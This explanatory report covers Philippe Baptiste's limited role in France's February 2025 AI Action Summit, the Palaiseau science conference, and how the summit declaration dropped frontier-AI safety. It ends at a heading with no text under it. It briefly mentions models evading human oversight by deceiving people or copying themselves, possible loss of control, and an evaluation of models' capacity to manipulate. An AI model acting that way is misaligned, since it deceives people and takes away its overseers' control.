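# Philippe Baptiste and the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

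## The minister, the summit and who was responsible for what

Philippe Baptiste is a French computer scientist and research administrator who became minister for higher education and research on 23 December 2024. Seven weeks later, on 10 and 11 February 2025, heads of state, company executives, researchers and campaigners met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence that France co-chaired with India. The summit week began on 6 February with two days of scientific talks at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of engineering schools in Palaiseau, south of Paris. Although research was part of Baptiste's portfolio, other people made most of the decisions behind those talks before he took office.

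### Three summits

The Paris summit followed two earlier ones, according to the law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. The UK and South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which kept the safety agenda and added innovation and inclusion. French officials at first used a similar name for their own meeting. In July 2024 the Ministère de l'économie, in its *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier*, lent a part-time budget adviser to the secretariat of a "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle" (*sécurité* can mean safety or security). By late November the name was AI Action Summit and the aims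 were wider. In the official *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers set three aims: to give many more people access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI less damaging to the environment, and to make global AI governance effective and inclusive.

### From scheduling to government

Baptiste's research was in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best choice among a finite but enormous number of combinations. A classic example is scheduling, which involves deciding which machine should do which job, and in what order, so that the work finishes on time. The field lies between operational research and artificial intelligence, and is much older than the chatbots that had drawn heads of state to AI. In 2000 his doctoral thesis won the Cor Baayen Award, a European prize for young computer scientists.

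According to the Les Rencontres Économiques biography *Philippe Baptiste*, he took his doctorate at the University of Technology of Compiègne, joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 1999, and worked at IBM's Watson Research Center from 2000 to 2001. From 2002 to 2012 he taught at École Polytechnique, where he headed the computer science laboratory. (The school is now part of IP Paris, which hosted the scientific days.) He ran the strategy and innovation department in the ministry's research directorate from 2013, became deputy chief executive of the CNRS in 2014, and spent 2016 and 2017 as scientific director and then chief technology officer of the oil company Total.

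In May 2017 he returned to the ministry as chief of staff to the minister, Frédérique Vidal. News Tank, a specialist news agency for education and research, lists his later posts in *Nous ne pouvons pas transiger avec les libertés académiques* (2025). He advised the Prime Minister on education and higher education from November 2019 to July 2020, then spent about five months as a partner at Gamma, the Boston Consulting Group's data science arm. He was president of CNES, the French space agency, from April 2021 until he entered the government.

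He therefore took office knowing both the discipline and the ministry. In *Discours de passation des pouvoirs*, his handover speech of 24 December 2024, Baptiste (2024) called himself "a researcher, first and foremost". He mentioned AI twice but did not mention the summit. He thanked Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, for her work on French sovereignty in the field, and praised researchers at Inria, the national computer science institute, for combining AI with weather forecasting, with results he considered much richer than those of the American technology companies. He also promised an "open" view of research, by which he meant willingness to talk to everyone with a stake in it, not the release of models, code or data.

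### What his ministry controlled

Baptiste was a junior minister at the time of the summit. The Présidence de la République's *Décret du 23 décembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024) made Élisabeth Borne the full minister for education, higher education and research. Baptiste served under her and attended cabinet only for business within his remit. In his speech he compared the arrangement to the one in 1988, when Hubert Curien served as research minister alongside Lionel Jospin. Baptiste became a full minister in October 2025.

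The same decree moved responsibility for AI from the research ministry to the economy ministry. Since September 2024, Chappaz had been secretary of state for AI and digital affairs under the research minister, then Patrick Hetzel. In December she became minister delegate for the same subjects under the economy minister, Éric Lombard. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, describes her attachment to the research ministry as short-lived. Baptiste's ministry therefore lost the AI portfolio on the day he arrived, and before the summit he never held as strong a position on AI as Hetzel had.

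Baptiste remained responsible for the universities and public research bodies, including the CNRS and Inria, although the research ministry shares supervision of Inria with the economy ministry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of one committee hearing shows that he also answered to deputies for the higher education and research budget.

Through these institutions the ministry had a part in the national AI strategy, which began in 2018. The strategy's second phase, from 2023 to 2025, had a budget of about €1.06 billion, 65% of it for research and higher education. Several bodies shared authority over the money. The Cour des comptes places the national coordinator for AI inside the economy ministry and says Inria was responsible for coordinating research and advanced training. The funds came from France 2030, an investment plan that a secretariat runs on the Prime Minister's behalf,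 and any decision above €15 million needed the Prime Minister's approval. When the government presented the strategy's third phase on 6 February 2025, the day the scientific talks began, it was the Prime Minister, François Bayrou, who signed the preface to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025).

The largest item in the research share was the IA Clusters, nine university centres for AI research and training that share €360 million. The state chose them with the help of an international jury. Four had already received support in the first phase of the strategy, as interdisciplinary AI institutes. The grants range from €20 million each for the centres at Paris-Saclay, Toulouse, Côte d'Azur and Rennes to €75 million for the one at Université Paris Sciences et Lettres, and companies also contribute. Together the nine aim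 to train about 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The national research funding agency handles the grants and Inria steers the programme, and both monitor it with two directorates of Baptiste's ministry. The government announced the scheme in November 2021 and first committed money to it in November 2024, a month before Baptiste took office.

### Who ran the summit

The summit was President Emmanuel Macron's project. His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, told deputies on 5 February 2025 that he had decided to hold it more than a year earlier, after the Bletchley Park summit (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, 2025). In March 2024 Macron put her in charge of organising it, according to a handbook from the French United Nations association, AFNU (2025). Bouverot, an engineer by training, chairs the board of the École normale supérieure and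 had just co-chaired the government's commission on AI.

She had a secretariat and five thematic envoys. An international steering committee, with representatives of about 40 countries and institutions, met five times to give the envoys broad direction. The contact groups that prepared the summit's results began meeting in the summer of 2024 and involved more than 700 people. The foreign ministry coordinated the contributions of other parts of the French state. The AI Action Summit press kit's account of these preparations mentions "a number of French ministries" but does not name Baptiste's.

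The work ran along five tracks, each with its own envoy:

- Public interest AI (Martin Tisné) dealt with AI that serves needs such as health or education and does not exist mainly for profit. France wanted a new international platform to share data, open models and other tools.
- Future of work (Sana de Courcelles) covered jobs, training and working conditions, with a plan for a network of observatories to measure what AI does to them.
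- Innovation and culture (Roxanne Varza) took in the spread of AI through the economy, copyright and payment for creative work, and AI's environmental costs.
- Trust in AI (Guillaume Poupard) was where safety and security belonged, together with cyberattacks, malicious use and the manipulation of information. It was also to take stock of the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had already made.
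- Global governance (Henri Verdier) addressed the overlap between existing international schemes. By the organisers' count seven countries took part in all the main ones and 119 in none. India co-chaired this group.

The summit had no separate track for research. Scientists sat in the contact groups, and the organisers spoke of producing "science, solutions and standards", but only the two days in Palaiseau were devoted entirely to science.

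Chappaz was the government minister who spoke for the summit. The French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) records that on 29 November 2024 she, Bouverot and Bruno Bonnell, the head of France 2030, launched a call for AI projects to present there. Her press office still used a research ministry address at the time. In March 2025, by then at the economy ministry, she gave deputies the government's account of the summit. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of that hearing records that she called it an immense success.

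### The scientific days Baptiste inherited

The research ministry had committed to the scientific days before Baptiste arrived. On 19 November 2024, under Hetzel, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche (2024) presented a roadmap with one page on AI. The ministry planned to organise "scientific days" as part of the February summit, with the stated aim of increasing France's influence and ability to attract talent. The days appeared under the heading of a European "third way" for AI, alongside balanced regulation favourable to innovation and the training of top-level experts. On the same page, the ministry also promised more computing power for researchers and companies, and the use of AI as a teaching tool in universities. Chappaz had her own slot in the presentation.

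A week later, while Baptiste was still running the space agency, the dates were public. *AI Action Summit* (2024), a French briefing for other EU governments that the Council of the European Union circulated, listed the science days as 6 and 7 February, "organized by the French academic community". They were meant to share new AI research, present research on AI's effects on societies, and demonstrate what AI could do for other sciences.

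Thierry Coulhon, the president of IP Paris, said the Élysée and the summit secretariat had suggested that his institute host the conference. He was speaking on its second day, in News Tank's interview *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l'économie, la société, l'humanité »* (2025). The proposal suited him because IP Paris was already thinking about an event to launch its own IA Cluster, Hi! Paris. Professors Michael Jordan (Berkeley and Inria) and Eric Moulines (École Polytechnique) directed the conference. Coulhon said the scientific committee brought in the CNRS, Inria, the atomic energy commission CEA, Université Paris-Saclay and the IA Clusters. He presented this as a decision to open the event to everyone from the start to avoid the usual French institutional quarrels.

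Coulhon had reasons to present his institute's role generously, but he credited others with initiating the invitation, which makes his account more believable. He also knew how the Élysée worked, having advised Macron on higher education and research from 2017 to 2020. For much of that time Baptiste was doing related work for the research minister and later for the Prime Minister, so the two men very probably knew each other. There is no sign that this affected the choice of host. Baptiste's ministry also did not have the main say over IP Paris, which answers jointly to the economy and defence ministers. The research ministry only helps set its academic strategy.

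Coulhon mentions Baptiste once in his account, when he says that Baptiste and Chappaz visited and saw how three biology laboratories used AI. The projects were very different, Coulhon said, but all relied on AI "massively". He did not date the visit or name the laboratories. If the two came as ministers, the visit took place in the roughly six weeks between Baptiste's appointment and the conference. Coulhon told the story to illustrate the event's first working title, "Science for AI, AI for Science". He said the organisers soon found this too narrow and added AI's effects on society. The visit probably did not prompt that change, since research on those effects was already part of the plan that France sent to other governments in November.

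Very little of the scientific programme can be credited to Baptiste. The date, the host and the broad subject came from the presidency, Bouverot's team, Hetzel's ministry or the academics at IP Paris. When IP Paris announced the event in *AI, Science, and Society*, Bouverot was due to open it. Two bodies under the supervision of Baptiste's ministry, the CNRS and Inria, helped to plan the content, but no record has been found of him instructing them or choosing a speaker or theme. He may have helped in the last weeks with money, staff or a phone call, but no record of that has been found either.

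## The AI, Science and Society conference, 6 and 7 February 2025

The full title of the conference in Palaiseau was "AI, Science and Society: Connections, Collectives and Collaboration". The subtitle was close to the interests of the general chair, Michael Jordan, who studies how many people and machines behave together more than what a single machine can do alone. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, he had joined the institute on an industrial chair of its foundation. Eric Moulines was the local chair. Both sat on the ten-member scientific committee. IP Paris listed seven of the ten as members of an IA Cluster, but only four of the nine clusters were represented.

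In *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), the host, Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), counted 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, with 12 plenary sessions, nine keynotes, seven symposiums and nine round tables. Thierry Coulhon had told News Tank to expect more than 4,000 people but only about thirty speakers, probably counting only those in the main sessions. IP Paris's outline programme listed eight symposiums, one more than its later count.

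The programme covered both the original theme, "Science for AI, AI for Science", and a later addition, AI's effects on society. The first day was mostly about the technology: generative AI, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the theory of foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The second day had symposiums on sustainability, mathematics, health and education, followed by an afternoon on economics and politics. Coulhon said that an economist talking about growth was still doing science and that the conference would keep out of the summit's geopolitics. In his opening speech, however, he told the scientists that they had a responsibility to share their insights and questions with world leaders.

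### Baptiste at the conference

Baptiste was one of three French ministers who attended, according to the host. The others were Clara Chappaz and Thani Mohamed Soilihi, who was responsible for Francophonie and international partnerships. Institut Polytechnique de Paris's press release before the conference listed Chappaz and Anne Bouverot for the opening and did not mention Baptiste. Bouverot, Coulhon and Laura Chaubard, the president of École Polytechnique, gave the opening speeches.

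No written record of anything Baptiste said at the conference has turned up. The outline programme includes a closing speech on 7 February but doesn't name the speaker. Recordings of both days are on YouTube. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026) lists him as the closing speaker for the anniversary event on 9 February 2026.

### What the scientists argued

Jordan's main argument was that regulators should regulate sociotechnical systems "at the level of their equilibria" and leave the underlying algorithms alone. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and companies that use it, such as a navigation app and its drivers. It is in equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior.

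In another session, Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gave an example that helps explain the point. An app predicts that a road will be clear and sends drivers down it, but so many follow the advice that the road jams. An inspector who read the app's code might find nothing wrong, because the jam depends on both the code and how drivers respond to the app.

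Jordan applied the idea to privacy. People often accept some loss of privacy in return for a benefit, and he suggested that their willingness to do so could inform regulation. He also proposed a new discipline combining computer science, statistics and economics. McDermid (2025), a safety engineer at the University of York, called the keynote brilliant in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*. However, he thought the discipline should also include safety engineering, sociology and ethics, because real trade-offs involve more than two parties playing a game.

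Jordan's proposal is also difficult to time, because a regulator can observe an equilibrium only once a system is in use and has to predict it before then. That may be good enough for prices, traffic or online advertising, where the regulator can correct the rules as behaviour settles. It works poorly for a harm that one user could cause on one occasion, such as with help making a biological weapon. The obvious safeguard against that harm is to test the model before its release, which means examining the technology itself. Jordan's principle therefore suits markets and platforms better than it suits the dangers that had dominated the Bletchley summit.

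Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke about what machine learning still lacked. He wanted researchers to aim for systems with "a true representation of the world", able to learn, reason and plan. According to McDermid, who found this talk "more caustic", LeCun said that babies learn faster than language models and learn things the models miss, including how physical objects behave. By the age of four, he said, a child has seen more data than developers use to train a large language model. If so, text is a narrow source of data, and training on more of it may not teach models what they miss.

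The comparison depends on counting everything a child sees as data, although much of it repeats what the child saw a moment before. LeCun also cited Moravec's paradox, that some things easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. The paradox weakens any argument that uses a toddler's skills to show the limits of AI in general. A system can be clumsy with physical objects and still excel at mathematics or programming, as later models have done.

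Other speakers agreed with parts of LeCun's diagnosis. Eric Xing, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, said that language models mainly predict the next word and cannot handle skills that are hard to put into words, such as swimming. Ana-Paula Correia (2025), who followed the first day online, wrote that Xing, like LeCun, proposed "world models" as a way forward. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute wanted AI to incorporate principles of cause and effect. Emmanuel Candès of Stanford was more encouraging about existing methods, presenting a mathematical reasoning model that, according to the host, could rival traditional approaches with a thousandth of the training data.

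IP Paris, the host, went further and reported that "a consensus emerged" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of task. According to its summary, participants agreed that AGI did not yet exist and might never exist in its classical definition. IP Paris also called the debate intense, and it gave no vote or list of those who agreed. Few people in February 2025 would have disputed that AGI did not yet exist. Jordan did not go as far as saying that it might never exist. He dismissed claims by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that AGI was close as "hype and hysteria", but an AFP report in the Kuwait Times, *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris*, also quotes him as saying that it "will happen someday".

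Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, said that the discussion had to go "beyond mere AI safety". She saw the main question as how to design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy, and she rejected both purely technocratic and purely capitalist ways of governing AI. Her argument is persuasive because a system can pass every safety test and still leave people with less say over their lives, for instance if a few companies own it and nobody can contest its decisions. But "beyond" could mean either that safety is necessary but not enough, which most safety researchers would accept, or that safety has already had too much attention. The host's short account does not make clear which she meant. The first view is easier to defend, since citizens cannot direct a system that its own developers cannot control.

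The economists disagreed mainly in tone. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford said AI was speeding up coding and research, but that growth would depend on education and public investment. Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France was more optimistic and expected AI to accelerate innovation itself by helping discover materials and design products.

### The case for open models, and the objection

According to the host, a majority of the scientists favoured "open-source and transparent AI" to stop a few large technology companies from gathering too much power. The host did not say how many scientists spoke on the question or who they were. It also did not say whether they meant releasing a model's code, its training data, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) or all of these.

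The reasoning is clearest for weights. A company that keeps its model closed decides who may use it, for what and at what price, and outside researchers can study only what the company lets them see. If it publishes the weights, a university or small firm can run the model on its own machines, examine it and adapt it, even if it could never afford to train one. Publishing weights makes users less dependent on the supplier, but it does much less to spread the power to build the next model, which still takes more chips, data and money than most organisations have. Some of the advocates may also have had an interest in the outcome, since Meta, LeCun's employer, was then releasing the weights of its Llama models.

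The safety objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them afterwards. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, ban a user and repair a fault for everyone at once. A user who downloads a model can remove its safeguards through further training and run it where the developer cannot see it. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year later, the copies will still be circulating. This matters little for a model that can do no great harm, but it matters more as models become more capable.

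Supporters of release reply that an open model should be compared with what a malicious person could do without it, using search engines, textbooks and closed models whose safeguards also fail. They add that open models help defenders, who can look for weaknesses and build protections without asking a company's permission. Both replies are reasonable. They are strong for a small model that predicts protein structures, but would be much weaker for one that gave a novice working help with a biological weapon. A general majority for openness does not settle which models should be released, and the host did not report that anyone at the conference tried to settle this.

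An invitation-only meeting on the evening of 6 February, listed by the OECD, covered how to build a system of assurance and accountability for open models. Assurance means independent checks that a model behaves as its developer claims. Developers can also give outsiders something to check by publishing code, data or test results without releasing the weights, though this is less useful to a small firm that wants its own model.

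### How far the programme covered risk

Most of the documented discussion of risk took place in a symposium called "The road to trustworthy AI", on the first afternoon. École Polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025) summarises the talks, which dealt mainly with harms from systems already in use:

- Jean-Michel Loubes of Inria spoke about bias. He described an algorithm that recommends jobs from biographies. When researchers changed the masculine pronouns to feminine ones, its suggestion changed from surgeon to nurse.
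- Hardt discussed predictions that alter what they predict. YouTube estimates which video will hold a viewer's attention and puts it first, and viewers then watch it partly because it comes first. The more powerful the platform, the larger the effect.
- Michael Krajecki, of the defence ministry's AI agency, explained the European Union's AI Act, under which model designers must prove compliance and companies that deploy someone else's system are also accountable.
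- Aymeric Dieuleveut of École Polytechnique presented federated learning, a method that trains a shared model while each user's data stays on the user's own device. His team studies how such networks can withstand a participant who tries to disrupt the training.

The fifth speaker, Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, asked who decides whether an AI system deserves trust, and on whose behalf. McDermid remembered her remark that trust comes from keeping commitments, and applied it to the AI companies that published or updated safety commitments at the summit. He wrote that the companies had yet to show how they would keep those commitments.

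Dieuleveut's work on sabotage comes close to security in the narrower sense. But École Polytechnique did not report any discussion of weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control at the session, and none of the five speakers worked for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models for such dangers. IP Paris's website introduced 20 of the conference's 94 speakers, none of them from a safety institute, though some of the others may have been. McDermid talked to staff from the British, Canadian, French and Japanese institutes during the week, but he did not say that they spoke in Palaiseau.

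The speaker most likely to raise the gravest risks was Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He was scheduled to speak in a plenary session on 7 February, between Jordan and Allen. IP Paris, the host, described or quoted 13 speakers in its summary of the conference, but not Bengio.

On 6 February Bengio presented the first International AI Safety Report, which he had supervised, at the École normale supérieure in Paris. He said proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing", and that he feared humans could lose control of AI systems in the longer term, according to The Sun Malaysia's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. McDermid, who had contributed to the report, heard him present it and recalled that the pace of change worried him most. AI had advanced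 significantly since the report was completed in late 2024.

### The other conference

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, also held its first conference in Paris on the same two days, at the OECD's headquarters. It was free to attend and streamed online. The announced speakers included the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, and three Nobel laureates: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

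The tone was more urgent than in Palaiseau. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened by saying that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, but was pursuing a third option. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* recounts that he compared the situation to all of humanity boarding an aeroplane that had to stay in the air for ever, with no safety standards. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry.

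The two events did overlap. Stiglitz disputed that market forces alone would align AI with the public good, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a position not far from Allen's. Google DeepMind had a speaker at each event, Joëlle Barral in Palaiseau and Anca Dragan at the OECD. The larger difference was in the participants' assumptions. In Palaiseau, several of the best-known speakers doubted that current methods would lead to general intelligence, and the host presented those doubts as the shared view. The OECD conference began from the premise that AI was advancing faster than the rules for it.

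The IASEAI conference mainly brought together people already committed to AI safety, according to *IASEAI '25* (2025) by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group whose representative attended. The group argued that the debate had to reach sceptics of regulation too. Many such sceptics were at the Palaiseau meeting, which took place at the same time about half an hour away. The Palaiseau meeting was the summit's official scientific event, so the fuller discussion of extreme risk, at IASEAI, took place outside the official programme. IASEAI met in Paris again in 2026, at UNESCO, with more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026).

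### The government's AI committee

While the scientists were meeting on 6 February, ministers gathered at the Hôtel Matignon, the Prime Minister's office, for the interministerial committee on AI (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle), which launched the third phase of the national strategy. Several of its measures concerned Baptiste's field. The committee promised new AI research chairs, with senior permanent posts attached, to attract foreign researchers and bring French ones home, but did not specify their number or budget. A new unit called Choose France for Research would help researchers move to France. The committee also listed the IA Clusters, whose funding was not new.

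The committee also planned to back a few very ambitious research and development projects in fields such as health and industry, where technical obstacles were holding up the use of AI. Inria and the CEA would help choose the priorities. Paris Santé Campus, a centre for digital health, was to bring the organisations working on medical AI into a single project. For computing power, the government pointed to its public supercomputers, including the planned Alice Recoque machine, with the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

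The committee was more cautious about openness than the majority reported from Palaiseau. It praised France's open-source companies and software, including Mistral, Hugging Face and the scikit-learn library. But it wanted the new projects to balance proprietary and shared products so that competitive French "champions" could emerge. The projects would have to make their technology easier to access, but not necessarily by publishing weights or code.

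The government also presented its new safety body, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'IA (INESIA), which it had launched in January. INESIA would analyse systemic risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. It also gave France a place in the international network of safety institutes. The government called it the first such institute in Europe, but the United Kingdom already had one, so it was the first only in the European Union.

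Whether Baptiste took part in the committee is unknown. A press agency caption published by Hina (2025) lists François Bayrou at the table with Élisabeth Borne, Culture Minister Rachida Dati and Ecology Minister Agnès Pannier-Runacher. It does not mention Baptiste, but it describes one photograph, not the full attendance. Borne, as his senior minister, could speak for his portfolio.

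## The summit's turn from safety and how it was received

Heads of state and government met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three days after the scientists finished in Palaiseau. The summit produced a short declaration, a new foundation for public-interest AI and a promise of €109 billion of investment in France. The declaration contained almost nothing about extreme risks, the reason for the first summit in the series.

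### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris on paper

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misused a model on purpose or because a model acted against human intentions. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and held that the companies building such models had a particular duty to test them. They also addressed bias, privacy and development, but their closing plan of work was about frontier AI.

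Six months later, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to act on these warnings, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. According to the archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would assess its frontier models for severe risks before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. It would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below a threshold, it would not develop or release that model. Each company was to publish all of this in a safety framework before the summit in France.

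These promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that at the ministers' meeting in Seoul, 27 countries, including France, and the EU agreed to go further and develop shared thresholds. Their examples of severe risk were a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit.

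The Paris declaration contains no thresholds. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories give safety one short paragraph. They say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promise to keep addressing is to information integrity, roughly the spread of false or manipulated content, and they do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

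Cafétech's *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, a critical article in a French technology newsletter, counts 18 mentions of risk in the Bletchley declaration. The Paris declaration has one. Counting words is a crude test, but the plans for later meetings also moved away from safety. At Bletchley, governments had promised to continue their work on frontier risks at future AI Safety Summits. The Paris signatories looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand and two other conferences, none of them an AI Safety Summit.

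Most of the Paris text concerns subjects other than safety. The signatories wanted to improve poorer countries' access to AI and avoid market concentration. They also favoured solutions "focusing on open AI models" that complied with each country's rules, whereas the Bletchley declaration does not mention open models. The signatories did not define "open", so a government could sign without deciding whether developers should release a model's weights, code or training data. Advocates of openness also disagreed about which of these developers should release.

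The Paris summit was also the first in the series at which governments discussed AI's own energy use. At Bletchley, they had mentioned clean energy and climate as fields where AI could help. In Paris, they welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. France, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also announced a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, according to UNEP.

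In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli wrote that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is slightly too strong, since the signatories did call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They were also still concerned about potential harms such as energy use, disrupted jobs and market concentration. But they had dropped the idea that a particular model might be too dangerous to release.

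### Who signed

The published list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, though other counts differ slightly. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, and most news coverage was about those two countries. Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye, which all took part at Bletchley, are also missing from the list.

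The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The minister Twycross (2025) repeated these objections in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, and pointed out that Britain had signed other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

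Not everyone believed the British government's explanation for refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement with which the government disagreed. The Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought, in *The Paris AI Summit*, that Britain was partly aligning itself with Washington. Downing Street denied this, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

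The official reason for refusing to sign fits the declaration, which contains almost nothing on security. A note to the declaration, reproduced by the Digital Watch Observatory, limits it to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. That would explain why it omits military AI, but not why it omits the misuse of commercial models by terrorists or criminals, which governments had discussed at Bletchley under the same limit. Still, the stated reason does not fully explain the refusal, because a government can sign a weak text and ask for a stronger one later.

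The United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral governance and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If so, their reasons were nearly opposite to those of Britain, which wanted more on security.

### The foundation and the €109 billion

The declaration's main practical result was a platform for public-interest AI, set up as a foundation called Current AI. Its founder, Martin Tisné, had been the summit's envoy on the subject. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million at launch (some accounts give the same figure in euros) from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several American foundations. The money was for datasets in fields such as health and education, open-source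 tools, and ways of auditing AI systems and measuring their effects on society. Nine countries, including Kenya, Chile and Germany, joined as partners.

In his speech at the Grand Palais on 10 February, Macron announced €109 billion of private French and foreign investment, much of it for data centres (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He offered investors 35 sites, faster permits and electricity from nuclear power stations, and changed Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before, he said, so it could supply the new centres without taking power from households.

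Macron also said France would train 100,000 AI specialists a year, up from 40,000. This is essentially the target of the IA Clusters, and it was the part of the speech closest to Baptiste's portfolio. Macron thanked the ministers present as a group and did not name Baptiste.

Cafétech reported that €50 billion of the €109 billion was to come from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. Macron compared the total, relative to the size of the economy, with Stargate, the American data-centre project announced at the White House in January. Cafétech objected that Stargate was one project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, while the French figure added together many separate announcements. The objection is fair, because the total reflected what investors intended, and companies could still delay or shrink each plan.

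### What remained of safety

The strongest safety work was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio presented on 6 February. Governments commissioned it through the Bletchley process, and in Seoul they asked for a new edition in time for the French summit. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers the possibility that general-purpose AI could help someone cause a catastrophe or could itself escape human control. The declaration does not mention the report, although the signatories reaffirmed support for a separate scientific panel at the United Nations.

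The French government was also building some of the capacity that the declaration left out, through its new evaluation institute, INESIA. The summit programme included a test of models' capacity to manipulate, by Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates advanced models. The Seoul ministers had listed manipulation as one way a model might evade oversight, so this part of the earlier agenda survived in the official event.

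The companies' safety frameworks were due as well. Four more companies had joined the original 16, but in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted only 12 published policies in March 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one a month after the summit. According to CSIS, none of the companies that had complied presented its framework at the summit, and they instead used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products.

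This was a missed chance to test the Seoul promises. The companies had written their own rules, and the summit was the obvious place for governments to compare them and ask which would stop a release. The Paris declaration added no regulatory measures, although Bengio had said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that other such measures would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, which he welcomed.

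### The safety camp's complaint

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He predicted that AI systems would match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, security risks such as biological weapons and systems acting on their own, and the disruption of work. He argued that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and help outsiders measure the dangers.

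The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. CSIS reported that civil society organisations that had been enthusiastic after the Bletchley summit were extremely disappointed, because models had become much more capable since then, yet leaders were talking about accelerating.

Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues, by contrast, welcomed the move away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, and preferred the Paris emphasis on human rights, sustainability and work. They added that calls for regulation in the name of safety often came from large companies that stood to gain if new rules kept competitors out. They too wrote of a missed opportunity, by which they meant the leading democracies' failure to agree on regulation.

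Anthropic did have interests here. It already published a safety policy, so a duty to publish one would have been a small burden, and the chip controls Amodei favoured would have held back Chinese competitors. But the Oxford reply does not address his main examples. A terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen would be a problem for governments even if the pathogen did not threaten the whole species, and governments can guard against that while also protecting workers. Amodei's argument about speed has also held up well, because AI has advanced very quickly since the summit.

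### Vance's case for opportunity

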